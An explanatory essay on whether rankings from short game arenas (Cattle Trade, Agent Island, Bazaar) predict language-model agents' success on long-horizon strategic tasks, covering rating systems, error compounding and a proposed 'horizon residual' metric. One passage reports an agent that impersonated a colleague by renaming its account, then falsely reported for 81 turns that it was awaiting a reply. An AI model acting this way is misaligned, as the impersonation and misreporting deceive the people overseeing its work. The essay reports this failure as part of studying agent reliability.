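# Short Arena Games and Long-Horizon Strategic Competence in Language-Model Agents

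## What separates a short arena episode from a long-horizon strategic task?

Researchers often compare language models by having them play games, bargain and bluff against one another, and organisers rank the models by their results. Most of these contests end quickly, but many jobs that companies would like to hand over to AI systems last far longer. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an account of an experiment in which a model ran a small business, models' economic usefulness is limited by their ability to work for days or weeks without human help. It would therefore be useful to know whether rankings from short games predict which model would do best at, say, managing a simulated company for years against rivals. Answering that requires first defining "short", "long", "strategic" and "predict", all of which the literature uses loosely.

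### Agents, episodes and the context window

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It keeps nothing between calls and cannot carry out actions (*Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a 2026 glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models). To make a model act, engineers wrap it in software called a harness. The harness sends the model its instructions and the current state of the task, then carries out any tool call in the reply, such as a bid, a web search or a database query. It adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating until a stopping rule applies. Each pass through this loop is a turn. The model and harness together make a language-model agent.

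Sources define "harness" differently. Hugging Face separates the "scaffolding" (the instructions, the tool descriptions and what carries over between steps) from the "harness", which is the loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, counts the prompting as part of the agent and everything around the agent as harness. For comparing contests, the broadest definition works best, in which the harness is everything except the model, because any of these layers can change a score. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that testing an "agent" means testing the harness and model together. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) presents a card game built for language models, with a harness that capped replies at 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), set the models' reasoning effort to low and gave each player a scratchpad to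 update every turn. Its results table therefore ranks the models only under those settings.

An episode is one complete run of a game or task, ending in a score. Simulated environments usually contain chance, such as the order of a shuffled deck. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so two episodes with the same seed begin with the same shuffle. In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a football-management simulation, the seed generates the entire world, so two runs with the same seed can differ only through the agents' decisions. Those decisions can vary too, because a model may reply differently to the same text. The score from one episode therefore reflects both skill and luck, and only repeated runs can separate them. Short games are easier to repeat, and Müller and Müller ran 242 of them. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran each model on three seeds, and the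 least stable model's scores had a mean of 36.9 points and a standard deviation of 22.7.

The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and in November 2026 gave its size as one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, tool descriptions, earlier turns, tool results and the reply in progress all count towards the limit. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which engineers call context rot.

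Suppose, for illustration, that every turn adds 500 tokens. A 60-turn game leaves a transcript of 30,000 tokens, and the model can reread all of it before the last move. After 2,000 turns the transcript reaches a million tokens and fills even the largest of those context windows. Well before then, the harness must drop old text, compress it into a summary, or rely on a notebook that the agent writes for its own later use. The agent then has to work from what it or the harness kept instead of the full transcript.

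### The meanings of length

A task's length can be measured by the number of turns, the time simulated, the real time taken, the amount of text, or the depth of dependence between decisions, and a run can be very long by one measure and quite short by another. The median FM-Bench run covers 20 simulated years, stops 374 times for decisions, makes about 1,760 model calls and uses 61 million tokens, while the two human players who finished all 20 years took four and ten hours. The Decoder, a news site, reported that one run of the original Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business from 2025, took about 2,000 interactions, 25 million tokens and five to ten hours.

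Token totals overstate how much new text an episode contains, because the harness normally resends the history with each call. The 60-turn game above has a transcript of 30,000 tokens, but the model processes about 915,000. The FM-Bench total of 61 million tokens likewise includes text that the model had already read.

Turn counts depend on what a benchmark counts as a step and on how the agent works, so they are less objective than they look. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, excludes note-taking, checks of the current state and use of a Python interpreter from its step count, so agents make more tool calls than the count shows. An agent can also take many more turns than a task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a job of twenty operations to eighty. It describes an agent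 in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for an answer. The run lasted 22 minutes, and only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

Depth of dependence is the hardest of these to determine from a log. Suppose a bakery gives an agent one of two assignments. In one, the agent answers a hundred unrelated customer emails. In the other, it opens a second shop in ten steps, picking the district, then a site there, then a lease that suits the site, then a kitchen that fits the lease, and so on until opening day. If each email or step takes three turns, and each turn takes ten seconds and adds 500 tokens, the two assignments compare as follows.

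| | Hundred emails | Ten-step opening |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 300 | 30 |
| Simulated time | one afternoon | eight months |
| Clock time | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
| New text | 150,000 tokens | 15,000 tokens |
| Longest chain of dependent steps | 1 | 10 |

Answering the hundred emails takes more turns, clock time and text, while opening the shop covers more simulated time and has steps that depend more on one another. Suppose the agent gets each item right 95% of the time. It will answer about 95 emails well, and the five bad answers will harm only their recipients. The chance that all ten steps of the opening go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, assuming that a poor choice of district doesn't make the choice of site harder. The scoring rule also matters. If passing required a hundred perfect emails, the agent would pass less than 1% of the time, and the email task would look much harder than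 the opening, even though its items don't depend on one another.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in programming. A hundred independent renames take a lot of work but involve little dependence, while a database change that forces changes in storage, interface and client has only a few stages, each built on the last. They propose that benchmarks report both the number of stages and the length of the longest required chain of dependent stages. Both numbers depend on how someone divides up the task. Independent chores can also start to affect one another. If an agent keeps every email in its context window, the twelfth customer's complaint may influence its reply to the ninetieth.

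Human working time does not reliably separate short episodes from long-horizon tasks either. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it, but Peng and colleagues object that two tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in dependence.

No fixed number of turns is a good threshold for calling a task long-horizon. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, can break down after a handful of actions, while agents that browse websites cope with a similar number. Wang, Wen and colleagues instead define the term by function, calling a task long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. By that definition, the hundred emails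 are not a long-horizon task, and the shop opening is a modest one.

Episode length still matters in practice, because remembering ten decisions is rarely difficult. In most of the benchmarks that *TextAtari* (2025) surveyed, the median episode had about ten decision steps. TextAtari itself, which converts video games into text, has episodes of up to 100,000 steps. Petersson (2026) listed 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending business for one simulated year, and 175 or fewer for each benchmark from other developers on the same slide. Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, the company behind the original Vending-Bench and its successor.

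### What makes a task strategic

The shop opening has depth but no opponent. If landlords and suppliers follow their price lists, it is a planning problem, and a careful agent could plan it all on the first day. Wang, Gao and colleagues name four demands that turn such a problem into what they call management, and these work well as the features of a strategic task.

One difference is hidden information. In the football-management simulation, nobody ever sees a footballer's true ability, not even the club that owns him. Scouts supply estimates, and each scout has a permanent bias. Consequences also arrive late and accumulate, so the benefits of a youth academy and the harm from a neglected wage bill both take several seasons to appear. The environment adapts to the agent too. Each rejected bid raises the seller's hidden price, so a tactic that worked once works less well the next time. The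 agent must also pursue several objectives at once, because the club's board judges results and finances together and can dismiss the manager for failing at either.

A ten-minute bargaining game can contain a surprising amount of long-horizon strategy, and *Cattle Trade* is a good example. Three to five players collect sets of four animal cards through auctions and private trades. In a trade, one player offers money cards face down for an animal that both players hold. Some money cards are worth zero, so three cards may be worth 150 coins or nothing. The other player either takes the money unseen and gives up the animal, or makes a hidden counter-offer, in which case the higher total wins. Nobody gives change, so a player who pays 60 with a 100-coin card loses 100. The final score is the total value of the completed sets multiplied by their number, so three middling sets with a total value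 of 1,250 score 3,750 and beat two of the best, which total 1,800 and score 3,600.

The auction game has hidden information, rivals with their own aims, and a tradeoff between keeping coins and buying cards. It also has delayed consequences on a small scale, since coins a player wastes in an early auction are unavailable in a later one. The delay is clearer in *Agent Island* (2026), another contest between models. Seven players eliminate one player in each of five rounds, and then the eliminated players choose the winner from those who remain. A player who betrays someone in the second round can therefore lose the final vote because of it.

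A ten-minute game allows few decisions between a choice and its effect. A designer can declare each round to be a decade, but that lengthens only the simulated delay. With few decisions in between, an agent has few chances to forget why it made the choice, to act on a stale belief about it, or to let one small loss lead to the next. A short game also limits adaptation. In a four-player game of 50 to 60 turns, each player opens only 12 to 15 of them. If a rival bluffs in 30% of trades, an estimate of that rate from ten observed trades has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is too coarse to support much of a counter-strategy. A reputation for bluffing also has no effect in the next game unless the organisers carry it over.

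Wang, Gao and colleagues claim that sensible endgame behaviour, such as cutting investments that can no longer pay off, does not exist in short episodes. This seems too strong, because *Cattle Trade* has a simple endgame: leftover coins score nothing, so a good player should spend its cash as the deck runs out. The short game lacks the years of investing beforehand, in which an agent forms a habit that it must then notice and break.

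The literature does not apply these distinctions consistently. Müller and Müller call their game, *Cattle Trade*, long-horizon, and it is long compared with the social-deduction game Werewolf, which they list at 5 to 15 turns. Wang, Gao and colleagues class *Cattle Trade* as bargaining within a single session. A workable definition of a short arena is a contest whose episodes last minutes or a few dozen turns and whose organisers score it over many episodes. A long-horizon strategic task has hundreds or thousands of dependent steps, delayed consequences and other parties who pursue their own goals. By these definitions, *Cattle Trade* is at the upper end of the short arenas.

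### What "predicts" could mean

The weakest useful claim is that models that rank high in the short arena also rank high in the long task. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. It requires a fair number of models, with the same ones in both contests, preferably under similar harnesses. With 15 models, unrelated orderings produce a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5 about one time in twenty. On one FM-Bench seed, the order of 15 models after five years had a correlation of only 0.19 with the order after twenty. That result compares an early stage of a long run with its end, though, and rankings from a separate short game might correlate better or worse with the long task.

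A stronger claim is that a score on a short game can be converted into an expected result on a long task, such as a company's profit. The two are measured in different units. Müller and Müller rate players with TrueSkill, a system that infers skill from who finishes ahead of whom, so a rating has meaning only relative to the other players in the pool, while a company's bank balance is an absolute amount. One could fit a conversion using results from models that have done both. Alternatively, one could build the forecast from parts, as Peng and colleagues suggest for coding tasks. If an agent passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80% of the time, each from a clean starting point, the forecast for the pair is 72%. This works when the short tests are stages of the long task. A card game about cattle is not a stage of running a company, even if both involve haggling. The forecast can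 also be too low, because a full run may offer feedback and second chances that the separate stages leave out.

The remaining claim, that failing the short test rules out success on the long one, may not always hold. If it did, a buyer could drop the models that fail without paying for a long trial, though passing would guarantee nothing. The claim is most believable for elementary failures. Some models in *Cattle Trade* bid more than they had, and it is hard to imagine them keeping a firm solvent for years. But the game deliberately allows such bids and punishes them, whereas a business simulation might simply reject an order the agent cannot afford, so the weakness would never affect the firm's accounts. An agent that bungles one negotiation in five may also lose a short game decided by a single trade, yet make money on the other four in a long task.

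A short arena might correctly identify the three worst models in a field of fifteen without showing how the other twelve rank, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

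## What does a score from a short arena measure?

Most short arenas publish a rating based on who finished ahead of whom. Skill affects the rating, but so do the choice of opponents, the number of games and how the organisers treat illegal moves.

### Four arenas

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, launched Game Arena in August 2025 with chess. The public watched knockout exhibition matches, but the official ranking comes from an all-play-all schedule (Google, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*). Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced two more games, Werewolf and two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em poker, both with hidden information. In Werewolf, villagers try to identify the werewolves among them through conversation. On 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf.

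Connacher Murphy of Stanford University built *Agent Island*, the elimination game with a final jury vote. In each round, every player chooses another to talk to privately, makes a pitch to the whole group, votes in secret and updates its memory. GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games (68 of 152), compared with the 14% expected of an average player in a seven-player game.

Seven cheaper models and three scripted programs played *Cattle Trade*, the auction and bluffing game. Müller and Müller ran 60 games between models only and 168 in which one model faced three programs. They added 14 more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which entered late.

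Lech Mazur's *BAZAAR* simulates a market with four buyers and four sellers. Each has a private value for the goods, and all eight submit sealed quotes in every round. The software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks and sets the price halfway between them. Players see only the results of past rounds and cannot chat. Mazur has also built the Elimination Game (deception in a group), Step Race (cooperation against misdirection) and a public-goods game with punishment. His PACT pits one buyer against one seller for 20 rounds. Blockchain.News' *GPT5.5 Tops Negotiation Benchmark PACT* (2026) relayed a post that ranked GPT-5.5 first in May 2026, based on thousands of matchups.

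| Arena | Players | One episode | Games | Rating | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena (chess) | 2 | one chess game | over 100 per pair of models | Elo | August 2025 |
| Agent Island | 7 | five eliminations and a final vote | 999 | Plackett–Luce | May 2026 |
| Cattle Trade | 4 | 50–60 turns | 242 | TrueSkill | May 2026 |
| Bazaar | 8 | 30 rounds | about 2,000 | TrueSkill | July 2025 |

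### How wins become ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his system for chess in 1960. Every player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives a forecast. RTS Arena's *About Elo Ratings*, a guide from a site that rates language models, scripted bots and people on one scale, gives the expected score of player A against player B as

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Suppose A has a rating of 1500 and B has 1600. Then 10^0.25 is about 1.78, and A's expected score is 1/2.78, or 0.36. After the game A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how far a single game can move a rating. Lichess, a chess site, uses K = 24 in its own example. If A wins, it gains 24 × 0.64, about 15 points, and B loses as many, so they now stand at 1515 and 1585. If A loses, it drops about 9 points. A player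 that really does win 36% of such games gains 15 points about a third of the time and loses 9 the rest of the time, which cancels out. An Elo rating therefore settles where its forecasts match the results. Only differences count, and adding 300 points to everybody would leave every forecast unchanged.

Elo's formula covers two players, but a game of *Cattle Trade* has four. Microsoft's TrueSkill uses the whole finishing order. It tracks each player's estimated skill (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). A surprising result moves a rating further when σ is large, and σ shrinks as games accumulate. Both systems update ratings game by game, so the order of the games can affect the final ratings. To account for this, Mazur processed his games in 200 random orders and took the median ratings.

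TrueSkill does not account for the margin of victory. In *Cattle Trade*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a median score of 3,930 points, and TrackerAgent, a scripted card counter, had 3,550. TrackerAgent still has the higher rating because it won 53.6% of its games, while Gemini won 44.9%. The margin matters for estimating how much money an agent would make.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula behind Elo to any number of players. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) likens it to drawing balls from an urn without replacement, where each ball is a player and stronger players are more likely to be drawn early. The first ball drawn is the winner and the second is the runner-up. Agent Island has a winner but no second place, so Murphy needs only the first draw. Each model has a skill λ, and its chance of winning is its λ divided by the sum of all the players' λs. GPT-5.5 had an estimated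 skill of 5.64, GPT-5.2 had 3.10 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 2.86. Against six opponents with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64/11.64 of the time, or 48%. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Codex replaced two of those opponents, its chance would fall to 36%. Murphy uses the same formula to estimate skill from results, so a win against strong opponents raises a model's estimate more than a win against weak ones.

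### What a rating depends on besides skill

An agent's rating depends on its opponents. Müller and Müller rated TrackerAgent, a program that follows the same rules in every game, at 28.7 over 98 games, most of them between models only, and at 30.8 over 172 games in which one model faced three programs. EconomyAgent, another fixed program, went from 22.1 to 26.4. Ratings from different pools of opponents therefore can't be compared directly. Long tasks have the same problem when models compete in a shared world, as they do in one version of FM-Bench and in Vending-Bench Arena.

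One remedy is to give every model the same opponent. In TERMS-Bench, a price-negotiation test, the counterpart is a fixed program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests models at poker against a superhuman program that approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Scores then no longer depend on which other models entered, but the test is narrower. A model can at best break even in the long run against a perfect equilibrium player, so it gets no credit for being able to exploit weak players.

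A single number also cannot represent a cycle. Suppose A beats B in 70% of games, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 70%. If they play equally often, all three score 50% and get the same rating, and the forecast for every pairing is wrong by 20 percentage points. If C's developer then enters a second model that plays exactly like C, B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both, so B's overall score rises to 57% and A's falls to 43%. Fitted Elo ratings would put B about 70 points above A and forecast that B wins 60% of their games, although A still wins 70% of them. *Re-Evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* criticizes Elo mainly for this sensitivity to redundant entries and proposes a rating based on game theory instead.

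It is less clear how often real arenas contain such cycles. There were none at the top of *Cattle Trade*, where Gemini 3 Flash won most of its games against every opponent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a winning record against every model except Gemini 3 Flash. In Agent Island, however, results do depend on which models are playing. Jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, and the effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to detect for Anthropic's. The players have anonymised names, so the jurors may be responding to a familiar writing style. Murphy acknowledges that the scoring model does not account for this preference. It probably helps GPT-5.5 against models from other developers, but it can hardly explain a lead over GPT-5.2, which comes from the same developer.

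The number of games matters too. If two equal models play 100 games, one of them will win at least 60 about one time in twenty, which looks like an Elo gap of 70 points or more. Arenas need far more games when luck plays a large part. In 2015 four professionals beat the poker program Claudico by a large margin over 80,000 hands, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. Organisers can reduce the effect of luck. Provost and colleagues use a statistical correction that gives the same confidence with a tenth as many hands, and Softmax deals each shuffled deck twice with the seats rotated, so that both sides play the same cards.

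Error bars shrink slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a late-November weekly ranking from Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, the leader had 1527 ± 10 points from 4,255 votes, while a model with 84,109 votes had an error of ± 3 (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). The tenth-place model had 1501 points, so the leader's expected score against it was only 54%.

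Organisers also differ in how they rate players with few games. GPT-5.4 Pro played one game of Agent Island and lost it, but ranked 20th of 49, ahead of models that had played more than 200 games. This happened because every model starts from an assumed average skill of 1, and one loss barely changes that. The 95% interval for its skill ran from 0.02 to 3.35. Johns Hopkins APL's *Ranking Protocol*, for a variant of chess with hidden pieces, subtracts part of the uncertainty from each rating, so a program's rating rises about 20 points between its 10th and 100th game even if it plays no better.

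Illegal moves and timeouts can make a strong player look mediocre. A model that wins 60% of the games it completes but forfeits one game in five scores 48% overall. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* estimates playing strength separately from the ability to avoid forfeits, using about 38,000 matches by 57 models (and some people) in 30 games. Forfeits explain little of the results in *Cattle Trade*, where fewer than 1% of any model's replies were malformed and each got a retry.

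The rating also depends on how the model is run. In Bazaar, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 7.09 without extended reasoning and 6.34 with it, a gap of about two standard errors. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation arena, tests models both on their own and with extra software that tracks the state of the talks and plans ahead.

Organisers often present games as a way to avoid memorised answers, but this is more convincing for exact answers than for strategy. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early contest of this kind, lists protection from contaminated training data among its advantages, and Murphy argues that adaptive opponents limit the risk. A model cannot look up the reply to a pitch that another model has just written. It could, however, have learned strategy from the many books on chess openings, or from writing about the 1985 card game that *Cattle Trade* follows. Murphy also publishes the logs of all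 999 games, so a later model could train on the speeches that won. One could test for recall by changing the rules and checking which models' scores fall. This is fairly easy in *Cattle Trade*, because the size of a set and the number of animals are adjustable.

### What short games capture and what they leave out

Despite these faults, the ratings reflect real differences in play. In *Cattle Trade*, Gemini 3 Flash bluffed with worthless cards against bankrupt opponents and offered more than 500 coins to rich ones over valuable animals. A fixed set of questions wouldn't reveal this because it includes no opponents whose finances matter. By contrast, DeepSeek v3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 to 850 coins over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding, although Müller and Müller acknowledge that it may have been trying to get the card.

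Short games also take few model calls to repeat. The smallest version of the game takes about 50 calls, and one median FM-Bench run uses 1,760, enough for 35 such games. In Bazaar, where most models played 300 to 400 games, σ was around 0.25 on a scale where the models ranged from 4.15 to 7.37. That is precise enough to separate good models from poor ones, but may not be enough to rank the top three, which were within 0.21 of one another.

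Outside rankings also provide some support. The seven models' ranking in *Cattle Trade* has a rank correlation of 0.93 with their ranking in Chatbot Arena, the voting site's earlier name. For the six models also in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of standard tests, the correlation is only 0.26. The index scored some models at higher reasoning settings than the game allowed, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both figures are imprecise because they cover so few models, and neither comparison involves a long task.

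Google claims more broadly that planning and adapting in a game are analogous to the thinking that hard problems in science and business require. Chess rewards planning but requires almost no memory. The position on the board contains nearly everything a player needs, so a model that forgot every earlier move could still find the best next one. Agent Island requires players to remember promises, and they update a memory after each round. But the log of a sample game was about 221,000 characters, perhaps 55,000 tokens, which a current model could reread in full.

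The payoff also arrives within the same game, and then everything resets. This reset makes the error bars meaningful, because the statistics assume that each game is a separate trial. Softmax resets most completely, giving every player the same stack of chips at the start of every hand and carrying nothing over. In a company, by contrast, a manager who overpays for stock in March has less to spend in April.

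## How can one tell whether length itself makes an agent fail?

Agents fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, as they would even if every step were equally hard. An agent that passes each of four independent steps 80% of the time will pass all four about 41% of the time (0.8^4). This is called error compounding. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent can't repair its mistakes, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99.9% per step, an agent completes 95% of 50-step tasks but only 13.5% of 2,000-step tasks.

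Compounding of this kind widens the gaps between agents without changing their order. A second agent that gets 99.95% of steps right would complete 97.5% of the 50-step tasks, which is hard to tell apart from the first agent's 95%, but only 37% of the 2,000-step tasks. If two agents change order on the longer task, and there are enough runs to rule out luck, something besides compounding is affecting the results.

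The shape of a falling success curve can't show whether length itself makes an agent fail. Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that a p^n curve, where p is the chance of success at each of n steps, fit best for 28 of 36 model-task combinations. The models were old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. But accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third, which is inconsistent with a constant p. Chen and colleagues call independent compounding a useful null model, not a confirmed law.

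### The horizon residual

In July 2026 Peng and colleagues proposed comparing a long task with its own parts. The evaluator divides the task into stages, each with a test that shows whether it is done, such as "change the data model" or "update the API". The same agent, in the same harness, then attempts each stage from a declared checkpoint, which is a saved state where all the earlier stages are already complete. The declaration also fixes how much history the agent sees and what budget it gets. If q_i is the success rate on stage i, the expected success rate on the whole task is

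P_expected = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n

The agent also does the whole task from start to finish, many times, which gives P_observed. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In the paper's example, an agent passes each of four repairs 80% of the time, so its expected success rate on a full run is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. This means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as expected from its results on the separate repairs.

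A positive residual means that full runs go worse than predicted from the stages, and a negative residual means that they go better. If the residual is near zero, compounding is enough to explain the failures, at least as far as one can tell from the data. When both rates are close to zero, one can learn very little from the comparison.

The logarithm also lets the evaluator split the residual into one term per stage, by measuring how often the agent passes each stage in full runs after passing the earlier ones. If the terms were 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the evaluator would investigate the third repair first, though the error may have occurred earlier. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run's length.

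Estimating the residual takes many full runs. Suppose each repair gets 20 trials and the whole task gets 20 runs, two of which succeed. By the paper's approximation, the residual of 1.41 has a standard error of about 0.7, so its 95% interval is roughly 0 to 2.8. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the full runs, which are also the expensive part. With 100 full runs, the interval would shrink to about 0.7 to 2.1.

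### Separating the possible causes

A positive residual doesn't show that length caused the failures, because a long task can go badly for other reasons, such as some steps being harder than others. If the fourth repair involves a security constraint and the agent passes it only 40% of the time from a clean start, the expected rate is 20%, not 41%. Measuring each stage separately, instead of assuming they are all alike, reveals this lower expected rate. When comparing short tasks with long ones, the equivalent control is to match the difficulty of their stages.

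An agent may also fail because of its accumulated history. An early edit may have damaged the code, or irrelevant output may have filled the transcript. To test this, one can run the same later stage with the history kept, cleared, compressed or repaired, holding everything else fixed. Experiments of this kind have shown that errors in a model's earlier record can lower its later accuracy, even when the record's format stays the same.

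Peng and colleagues define a task's work exposure as the number of stages that can be checked separately, and its dependency depth as the length of its longest chain of dependent stages. The product formula doesn't include depth, so it gives the same forecast for ten unrelated chores and ten chained steps if their success rates are equal.

An evaluator can therefore vary depth on purpose. One version of a task might consist of four independent edits, and the other of four changes that build on each other, first to the database schema, then to the storage code, the interface and the client. If the agent passes the individual stages equally often in both versions but completes the chained version less often, the amount of work can't be the reason.

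### What coding agents show

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains of related fixes, nearly all of them three bugs long. The seven models tested fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each bug started from code with the correct fixes for all the earlier ones, and 36.5% when each started from the code left by the agent's own earlier edits.

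The later bugs weren't harder. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 fixed 61% of first bugs, 70% of second bugs and 76% of third bugs. When it built on its own earlier edits, it fixed 63%, 41% and 28%. Letting the agents keep their conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference (36.9%), which suggests that most of the damage was in the code. Where Jin and colleagues could trace a later failure to one shared file, the cause was usually something the agent had left out. Such omissions were about nine times as common as unnecessary changes.

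The horizon residual barely reflects this effect. The models fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they worked on their own edits. Taking these as the expected and observed rates gives a residual of about 0.16. The residual is small because a chain counts as a success only if every fix works, and an agent whose earlier fixes all worked starts the next bug from sound code. Most of the damage therefore falls on chains that have already failed. That damage would matter a great deal in a task where the run continues after a mistake and still earns a score, such as managing a simulated company.

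These figures cover chains of at most five bugs, and Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. An unfiltered set would probably give a starting figure below 58.9%.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences, with 98 development milestones in seven projects. Agents scored over 80% when they attempted each milestone from a reference copy of the code. When they had to keep building on their own work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

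These numbers aren't probabilities, so they can't be put into the formula. Each score is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of required tests that the agent makes pass) and precision (roughly, the share of changed test results that are improvements). Suppose a milestone requires 17 tests to start passing, and the agent gets 15 of them to pass but breaks 30 others. Its recall is 88%, its precision is about 35% and its score is 50%, even though a typical milestone has over 6,000 existing tests. Deng and colleagues found that agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate over a project, while the breakages accumulated. A test that breaks early and stays broken can also lower the scores on later milestones, so the fall in scores probably counts some mistakes more than once.

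A bad starting point can hurt an agent even without a long run beforehand. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models code that another agent had submitted as finished, although it still failed hidden tests. The models saw the original request and the code, but no transcript and no warning. On tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, success fell by 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points compared with clean starts on the same tasks, and the models' ranking reversed. In most of the failed runs (58.9% to 88.2%, depending on the model), exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. Some of what looks like a weakness over long runs may therefore be a failure to check work that looks finished, which a short test can measure.

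The residual can also be negative. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked requests to simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates on the separate parts predicted that the models would complete 41.4% of the 20-part chains, but they completed 74.4%, a residual of about −0.59. One reason is that the grading checks the final result and only some of the earlier steps. Successful runs made a median of 14 calls for 20 nominal parts, so the agents could evidently skip some of the work.

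Wan and colleagues' other explanation is that successes cluster within a run. Suppose an agent works out a service's conventions in half of its runs and then passes every part, while in the other half it passes each part 90% of the time. Its average on separate parts is 95%, which predicts that it will complete 36% of 20-part chains, but it would complete 56%.

### Applying the method to strategic tasks

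Peng and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say the method's value outside coding is an open question. Even in coding, two reasonable ways of dividing up a task could produce residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would report the range and draw no conclusion. A checkpoint taken from a reference solution can also give the agent hints, and separate tests may allow it more total time and more retries than a full run does. They would count it against their proposal if the residual added nothing to a plain comparison of reset and continuous runs. ChainSWE partly supports that objection, because the plain comparison showed damage that barely appeared in the residual.

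Running a company raises further problems because the outcome is an amount of money, not a pass or fail for each quarter. A pass mark such as making a profit every quarter would fail an agent that planned a loss, even when the loss was the best move. If the evaluator uses the money directly, the log ratio is undefined for a firm that ends in debt, because its balance is negative.

Companies can also recover from mistakes. Suppose a shop has a 10% chance of a bad quarter and goes bankrupt only after two bad quarters in a row. The product formula treats any bad quarter as fatal, so it predicts that the shop will survive ten quarters 35% of the time. The correct figure is 92%. If an agent's shop survives 70% of the time, the residual is −0.70 against the product formula, which makes the agent look better than its parts, and +0.27 against the baseline that allows for recovery, which makes it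 look worse.

Opponents add to the difficulty because they react to the agent's earlier actions. In FM-Bench, rejected bids push up the seller's price, so signing a striker is harder for an agent that has already haggled badly than for one that starts from a clean checkpoint. If the rivals are models that keep their own notebooks, their notes about the agent also affect how hard the next stage is.

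For tasks with retries, branching paths or stages that affect one another, Peng and colleagues recommend a checkpoint simulator instead of the product. For a simulated company, the simulator would have to save everything that influences the future, including hidden prices, the rivals' memories and the state of the random-number generator. It would restore that state many times, let the agent play one quarter with a different seed each time, and record where the company ended up. Each later quarter would start from the states, good and bad, that the previous quarter produced. The evaluator could then compare the predicted spread of final balances with the spread from uninterrupted runs.

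*RESCUE* (2026), a method for testing the alarms that monitor robots, already does part of this. It repeatedly restores one saved state and runs seeded branches from it until the robot succeeds or runs out of budget. It also requires a restored state to reproduce the original run. A business simulation would need the same check, because if the saved state omitted a variable, such as a supplier's resentment, every restored quarter could be slightly too easy.

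The evaluator must also decide what the agent remembers at each restart. If a fresh copy of the agent takes over the company's books every quarter without the transcript or notes, the effects of earlier business mistakes remain, but the agent has no memory of them. A difference in performance from the uninterrupted runs would suggest that the transcript and notes matter. But the fresh copy has also lost useful knowledge, such as which supplier cheated last year. A briefing could restore that knowledge, but it would also reveal which facts mattered, something the uninterrupted agent had to work out for itself.

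This test would be expensive but feasible. Playing each of FM-Bench's 20 seasons 20 times would take about 35,000 model calls, the same as 20 full runs. The evaluator would also need about 20 uninterrupted runs for comparison, far more than the three per model in the published results.

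## Do rankings from short runs match rankings from long ones?

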